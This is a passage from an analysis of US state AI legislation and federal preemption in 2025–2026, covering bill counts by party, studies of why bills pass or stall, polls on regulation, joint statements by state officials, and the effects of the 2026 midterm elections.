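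But some of these bills predate the order. Orrick described two Missouri bills on labels for AI-altered media when the order had been reported in the press but not yet issued. Legislators who filed bills in early December had not yet seen Trump's threat, and any bills that others decided in January not to file went unrecorded. According to Jones's summary of the CCIA review, nearly every state with an active session in 2026 considered AI legislation, so whole legislatures did not avoid the subject.

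### The missing figures for 2025

Measuring how the order affected each party's states would require the shares of Republican and Democratic trifectas that had acted by July 2025. Brennen reports that 39 states had acted by then but does not break that total down by party.

Only four states passed no AI law in the whole of 2025. Republicans held 23 trifectas that year, as in 2026, so even if all four states were Republican-led, 19 of the 23 (83%) passed one. Democrats held 15 trifectas, and by the same reasoning at least 11 of them (73%) did so. Passing some AI law was therefore normal under either party before the order. These figures are only minimums for a full year and cannot show which party's states had the larger decline by July 2026.

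Even a proper baseline would not establish what caused a change in the counts. A state that banned deepfakes in 2025 had less left to do in 2026. The order may also have encouraged some laws while discouraging others. If it provoked ten laws in Democratic-led states and prevented ten in Republican-led ones, the national total would not change. Brennen and colleagues thought that the attempt in Congress to block state AI laws had "kick-started" several efforts in Democratic-led states, including New York's RAISE Act. In December 2025, MultiState expected the order to have little immediate effect and suggested that legislators might become more aggressive to distance themselves from an unpopular president.

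### A party difference older than the order

Two studies published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, show how party mattered before December 2025. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined 385 AI bills introduced by October 2025. They looked for combinations of conditions, such as a state's wealth, population age and politics, that tend to go with many or few bills.

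The paper found two combinations associated with many bills: a younger population with a Democratic-leaning electorate, and high incomes with a Democratic governor. New York, California and Illinois fit both. States with a Republican-leaning electorate tended to have few bills, as did states with an older population and either low incomes or a Republican governor. The paper attributes the difference partly to scepticism about regulation and partly to a lack of money and expertise.

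Republican-led states were therefore already proposing less AI legislation before Trump threatened action against state AI laws. It would be a mistake to attribute a party difference in 2026 to the order without first allowing for this earlier one. The study covers far fewer bills than the 1,208 that MultiState counted for 2025 alone, and the combinations it identifies are associations, which do not show why legislators acted.

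*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, a second study by Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), examined which conditions were associated with bills failing to become law. The strongest was a weak business environment, followed by a workforce with little technical education. Bills also tended to fail in rich states with Democratic-leaning electorates, and the researchers speculate that powerful technology companies there resist regulation. Teri Olle also complained of such resistance in California.

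Another condition was a Democratic governor in a state that leans Republican, where a Republican legislature may not want to give the governor a victory. That could help explain why so few divided states had passed a law by July 2026. A planned repeat of the analysis with the 2026 results would compare the two years better than the totals do.

### AI bills stalling in Republican-led states

On 11 March 2026, Bloomberg Government reported that Republican-led states were "failing to advance" AI legislation while the White House pressed for a national standard. Less than four months later, Brennen counted 14 Republican trifectas with new AI laws, though this count conflicts with the earlier report less than it seems to.

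The Bloomberg Government report came very early in the year's lawmaking. Nine days later, the Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank, counted only 14 AI measures in 13 states, so most states of either party had not yet passed anything. Over roughly the next month, legislatures in 13 states enacted or substantially updated AI laws, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026), dated 30 April. Georgia and Nebraska gave final approval to their chatbot bills after the Bloomberg Government report.

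Its evidence also came mainly from two states, Florida and Utah. It acknowledged two exceptions, Indiana's insurance law and the law Texas passed in 2025. It reported that none of Utah's AI bills had passed, but several had, including one on sexual deepfakes. *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws* adds a Utah law that prohibits health insurers from using AI to deny care without a doctor's input.

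The report was right about the kind of bill that mattered most to the White House. It tracked individual bills, including one that would have made Utah the first Republican-led state with a frontier AI law. Brennen's percentages are based only on whether a state passed at least one AI law of any kind. Utah can therefore be a leading example of a stalled bill and still be counted, almost certainly because of its deepfake law, among the 14 Republican-led states in the July count.

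Bloomberg Government also contrasted narrow Republican bills with broader Democratic ones on high-risk systems and automated decisions. This contrast describes proposed bills better than enacted laws. Dozens of comprehensive bills against algorithmic discrimination failed across the country in 2025, and Colorado repealed its own law two months after Bloomberg Government's report. The clearest remaining party difference on broad AI laws in 2026 was over frontier models.

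## Polls and joint statements across party lines

Polls on AI regulation in general give little support to the idea that Republican-led and Democratic-led states treat AI differently because their voters want different things. On blocking state laws, Republican voters are less settled than Democrats, and their answers depend heavily on how the pollster asks.

### Concern about AI in both parties

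The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% of adults held this view, as did 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points for the whole sample and larger for each party, so the Republican majority is thin.

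About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans were more likely to call competition with countries such as China highly important. Trump gave that competition as a reason for the order, so his argument has a more receptive audience in his own party.

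Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats to handle it better, 21% trusted the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of it.

Other 2026 polls found smaller gaps between the parties. In a YouGov (2026) survey for The Economist from 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. A mid-May Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 voters found that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public interest first. The Miami Herald reported that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before release, in a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group.

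These results give state legislators little evidence of how voters view Trump's order, because a voter can want strict rules and still prefer that Congress write them. In another Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, but they did not necessarily have more faith in their state.

### Polls on blocking state laws

Most polls on preemption itself date from 2025, when Congress was considering the moratorium and then the defence bill. Groups with a stake in the outcome sponsored most of them.

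Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, surveyed 1,022 voters in May 2025 with the polling firm Echelon Insights. Republicans opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws by 50% to 31%, according to *New poll finds widespread bipartisan support among Americans for commonsense AI laws*. On another question, which included the argument that a ban could weaken online protections for children and teenagers, 68% of Republicans said Congress should not stop states from regulating, according to *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*.

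TechNet, the coalition of technology executives that later opposed Illinois's audit, got nearly the opposite result. TechNet (2025) reported that 76% of the 2,065 registered voters Morning Consult surveyed for it on 3 and 4 June preferred a single national policy on developing AI models "after hearing about options". In a second poll, of 1,978 registered voters from 22 to 24 November, the figure was 75% (TechNet, 2025).

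The wording of the questions helps explain those majorities. In November, TechNet (2025) asked voters to choose between a national policy and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", and 71% chose the national policy. The two answers account for all 1,978 respondents, so nobody was recorded as undecided. The question also did not offer a national minimum that states could exceed. In another question, TechNet told voters that states had considered more than 1,000 AI bills that year, then asked whether this "fragmented system" would make it harder to beat "adversaries like China". States enacted only a small fraction of those bills.

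Even in TechNet's November poll, only 17% of respondents said the president should make decisions on AI policy, while 49% chose Congress.

Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group that opposes preemption, sponsored the most useful poll for seeing how wording affects answers, because it asked one sample several versions of the question. According to Common Dreams, Tavern Research surveyed 2,257 likely voters for it on 24 and 25 November 2025. The table compares four results for Republicans from Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) with two from other polls. One of the two is from the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, which the think tank ran with YouGov in November 2025.

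| Poll | Choice put to respondents | Republicans for state power | Republicans for blocking states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Oppose or support the ten-year ban | 50% | 31% |
| Institute for Family Studies (Trump voters) | Oppose or support blocking states through a military spending bill | 43% | 25% |
| Demand Progress | Whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws | 47% | 41% |
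| Demand Progress | A national minimum that states may exceed, or a single standard that they may not | 38% | 46% |
| Demand Progress | Whether states may add rules to a federal standard, after a mention of transparency requirements | 44% | 40% |
| Demand Progress | Whether to block states through the defence bill, after each party's argument | 32% | 44% |

Republicans leaned towards the states when the alternative was simply a ban, but towards Washington when the alternative was a single national standard or when they heard that preemption would help innovation and national security. Several of these leads are small, and a lead of four or six points among one party's voters could easily be chance. Democrats in the Demand Progress poll favoured state power in all four versions, by 27 to 49 points.

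The Institute for Family Studies overstated its result when it wrote that majorities "across parties" rejected blocking state AI laws. Among Trump voters, 43% were opposed and 32% were unsure, so opposition was the most common answer but not a majority. Some opponents may also have disliked putting an AI provision in a military bill.

The Demand Progress poll also found that Republicans view AI differently from other industries. While 61% of Republicans worried more about the government regulating business in general too much than too little, 62% worried more that it would not regulate AI enough. The Republican sponsors in Utah and Georgia held a similar position, wanting AI rules while keeping their party's usual suspicion of regulation.

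A later poll concerned the House bill drafted by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigned against the bill, surveyed voters in both members' districts and reported wide majorities against it in each (*Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws*, 2026). The group published its results on 4 June, the day the draft came out, so respondents were probably judging the pollster's description of the bill.

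### The case for a single national standard

The Republican case for preemption begins with Kevin Frazier's point that one state's rules on training AI models effectively bind the whole country. Texans can't vote on a rule that California writes, so on this view preemption protects states from one another. A conservative who believes in states' rights can therefore consistently support a national standard.

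Supporters also share Trump's worry about start-ups, and add that state laws meant to restrain the largest developers might protect those developers from smaller competitors that cannot afford as many lawyers. In TechNet's June poll, 69% of voters agreed that a patchwork of state laws would have that effect. Linda Moore, who heads TechNet, made the same argument as Trump about the global AI race. TechNet also suggested in its polls that states may lack the technical knowledge to see when their own laws create security vulnerabilities.

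These arguments are strongest for rules on training and releasing powerful models. They are much weaker for rules on how a local insurer or employer uses AI, because states already regulate those businesses and can do so without requiring changes to the model. The argument about start-ups is also weak against the three frontier laws, which place their main duties only on large companies.

The main difficulty is that Congress has not written the national standard. A voter can prefer one federal rulebook to fifty state ones without agreeing to remove the state rules first, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. Obernolte's answer is to pass the three-year ban on state laws about model development together with federal rules for large developers. On 22 November 2026, he said Congress could still pass a bipartisan measure before the end of the year (Charles, 2026, *Governors Admit They Don't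 Understand AI*).

### What officials signed together

State officials of both parties had objected to preemption before Trump signed the order. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the moratorium, and in early June about 260 legislators from all fifty states did the same. Later that month, 17 of the 27 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, opposed their own party's leaders in Washington by asking congressional leaders to remove it. In November, 36 attorneys general opposed putting preemption in the defence bill.

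The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) represents state legislatures regardless of which party controls them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes an NCSL statement calling the moratorium a "clear overreach". Four days after the order, NCSL published "Partnership, Not Preemption", an article cited in EDUCAUSE Review's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws*.

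On 19 December 2025 NCSL joined four other bodies representing state governments, cities, mayors and states' chief information officers in responding to the order (NASCIO, *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order*, 2025). The five complained that the order "creates uncertainty around federal funding" and could lead to costly lawsuits. They asked Trump to reconsider and proposed a working group of federal, state and local officials to build a "strong, unified framework". They neither threatened to sue nor rejected national rules, which made the statement easier for Republican members to accept.

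Associations like these speak for their members without recording how each one would vote. Their statements are good evidence that opposing the order was respectable in both parties, but weaker evidence that most Republican legislators opposed it. LexisNexis (2025) reported that the push for federal regulation had divided Republicans, and quoted Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, defending states' right to make their own AI laws.

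By autumn 2026, officials were pressing Congress harder to act. In September, 23 states called for federal regulation, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). A week later, Maryland's Democratic governor, Wes Moore, said he and Indiana's Republican governor, Mike Braun, were forming a bipartisan group of governors. According to Sloan's *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (2026), the Democratic governors of Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia had taken steps in the past month to set standards for AI. Sloan's Republican examples, Spencer Cox of Utah and Greg Abbott of Texas, had acted on data centres.

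The group published its principles through the National Governors Association on 22 November. Two Democrats, Moore and Josh Stein of North Carolina, and two Republicans, Braun and Cox, led the group, according to the association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026). The group's full name, the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance, echoes the wording of Trump's order, which aims to enhance the country's "global AI dominance".

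The governors proposed that the federal government deal with national and international risks that arise as companies develop AI, while states keep the power to protect residents and govern how people and organisations use it (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘Humans must stay in control’*). They also called for independent safety reviews of advanced models and for developers to report serious incidents. They wanted federal and state rules that would not conflict or favour large companies over small ones.

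The governors were cautious about preemption but not hostile to it. Charles reported that they would judge any attempt to override state law against the association's existing principles on federalism. They divide development from use much as Obernolte does, and in doing so they accept much of the Republican case. This division could also leave little room for frontier laws like those of California and Illinois, even though those laws' requirements include safety reviews and incident reports. Cox and Braun could thus support strict rules for developers as long as the federal government wrote them.

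### The choke-point argument

Republican leaders in Utah and Florida did not bring major AI bills to a vote, even though many voters and officials in both parties appear to want to keep state rules. Brad Carson's explanation was that governors and speakers occupy a "choke point" where the White House can intimidate them.

Suppose 60 of a chamber's 100 members would vote for a bill. To defeat it on the floor, the White House would have to change ten votes. But if the speaker decides which bills get a vote, the White House has to persuade only the speaker, and the other members never have to take a public position. Legislators' private support and their voters' support then have no effect on the outcome.

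Carson also told Bloomberg Government that the rules the White House called onerous were what "80% of the country calls reasonable". That figure is too high for state AI laws in general. In the Demand Progress poll, only 52% said states should be allowed to make their own AI laws, while 86% wanted developers to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing new models. The Common Sense Media poll found 81% support for state laws protecting children's safety and privacy, according to Public Citizen.

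The Republican figures are also consistent with leaders blocking state bills out of conviction rather than intimidation. Among the party's voters, 46% preferred a single national standard and 38% disagreed, so a Republican speaker who shared that preference could block a state bill and reasonably expect to survive politically.

Voters may not punish a leader for siding with Trump on state AI laws. In a Demand Progress poll, 40% of Republicans said they would be less likely to vote for their member of Congress if that member supported a bill blocking all state AI laws, while 35% said they would be more likely to. That gap is narrow, and a politician may worry more about the president's displeasure. Carson nevertheless expected that "in the end, the voters will prevail", because they were increasingly angry about AI. Fiefia's primary victory in Utah is consistent with that prediction.

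### What the midterms changed

The November 2026 elections replaced many of the people who control those decisions. AI was "rarely the headline issue" in the campaign, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), so the results do not show how voters view preemption.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. On 6 November, ABC News' *Democrats flip statehouses in midterm wave* (2026) reported 54 Senate seats for Democrats and 44 for Republicans, with two races undecided. From January, Republican leaders will no longer decide whether a preemption bill reaches the floor of either chamber, which gives Obernolte a reason to act before then. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them, so a national standard will need support from both parties, whether it blocks stricter state laws or protects them.

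The change in the states was larger. Republicans lost a net 609 legislative seats, and Democrats took control of 12 more chambers, according to *GOP Lost Over 600 Legislative Seats* (Nichanian, 2026). Democrats gained trifectas in Arizona, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. If they kept the 16 they already had, they will hold 22. All six states had divided governments in 2026, and states with divided governments were the least likely to have passed an AI law by July. Democrats won a majority of both governorships and legislative chambers, ending an advantage Republicans had held since 2010, as News From The States (2026) reported in *In blue wave, Democrats flipped legislatures, won trifectas and toppled GOP supermajorities*.

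Democrats also won the state Houses in Georgia, North Carolina and Texas. In Georgia, where Republican legislators had checked a bill with the White House in 2026, a Democratic speaker will have little reason to do so. But Republicans kept the Senate in Georgia and Texas, so the White House can still ask Republican leaders there to stop a bill the House has passed.
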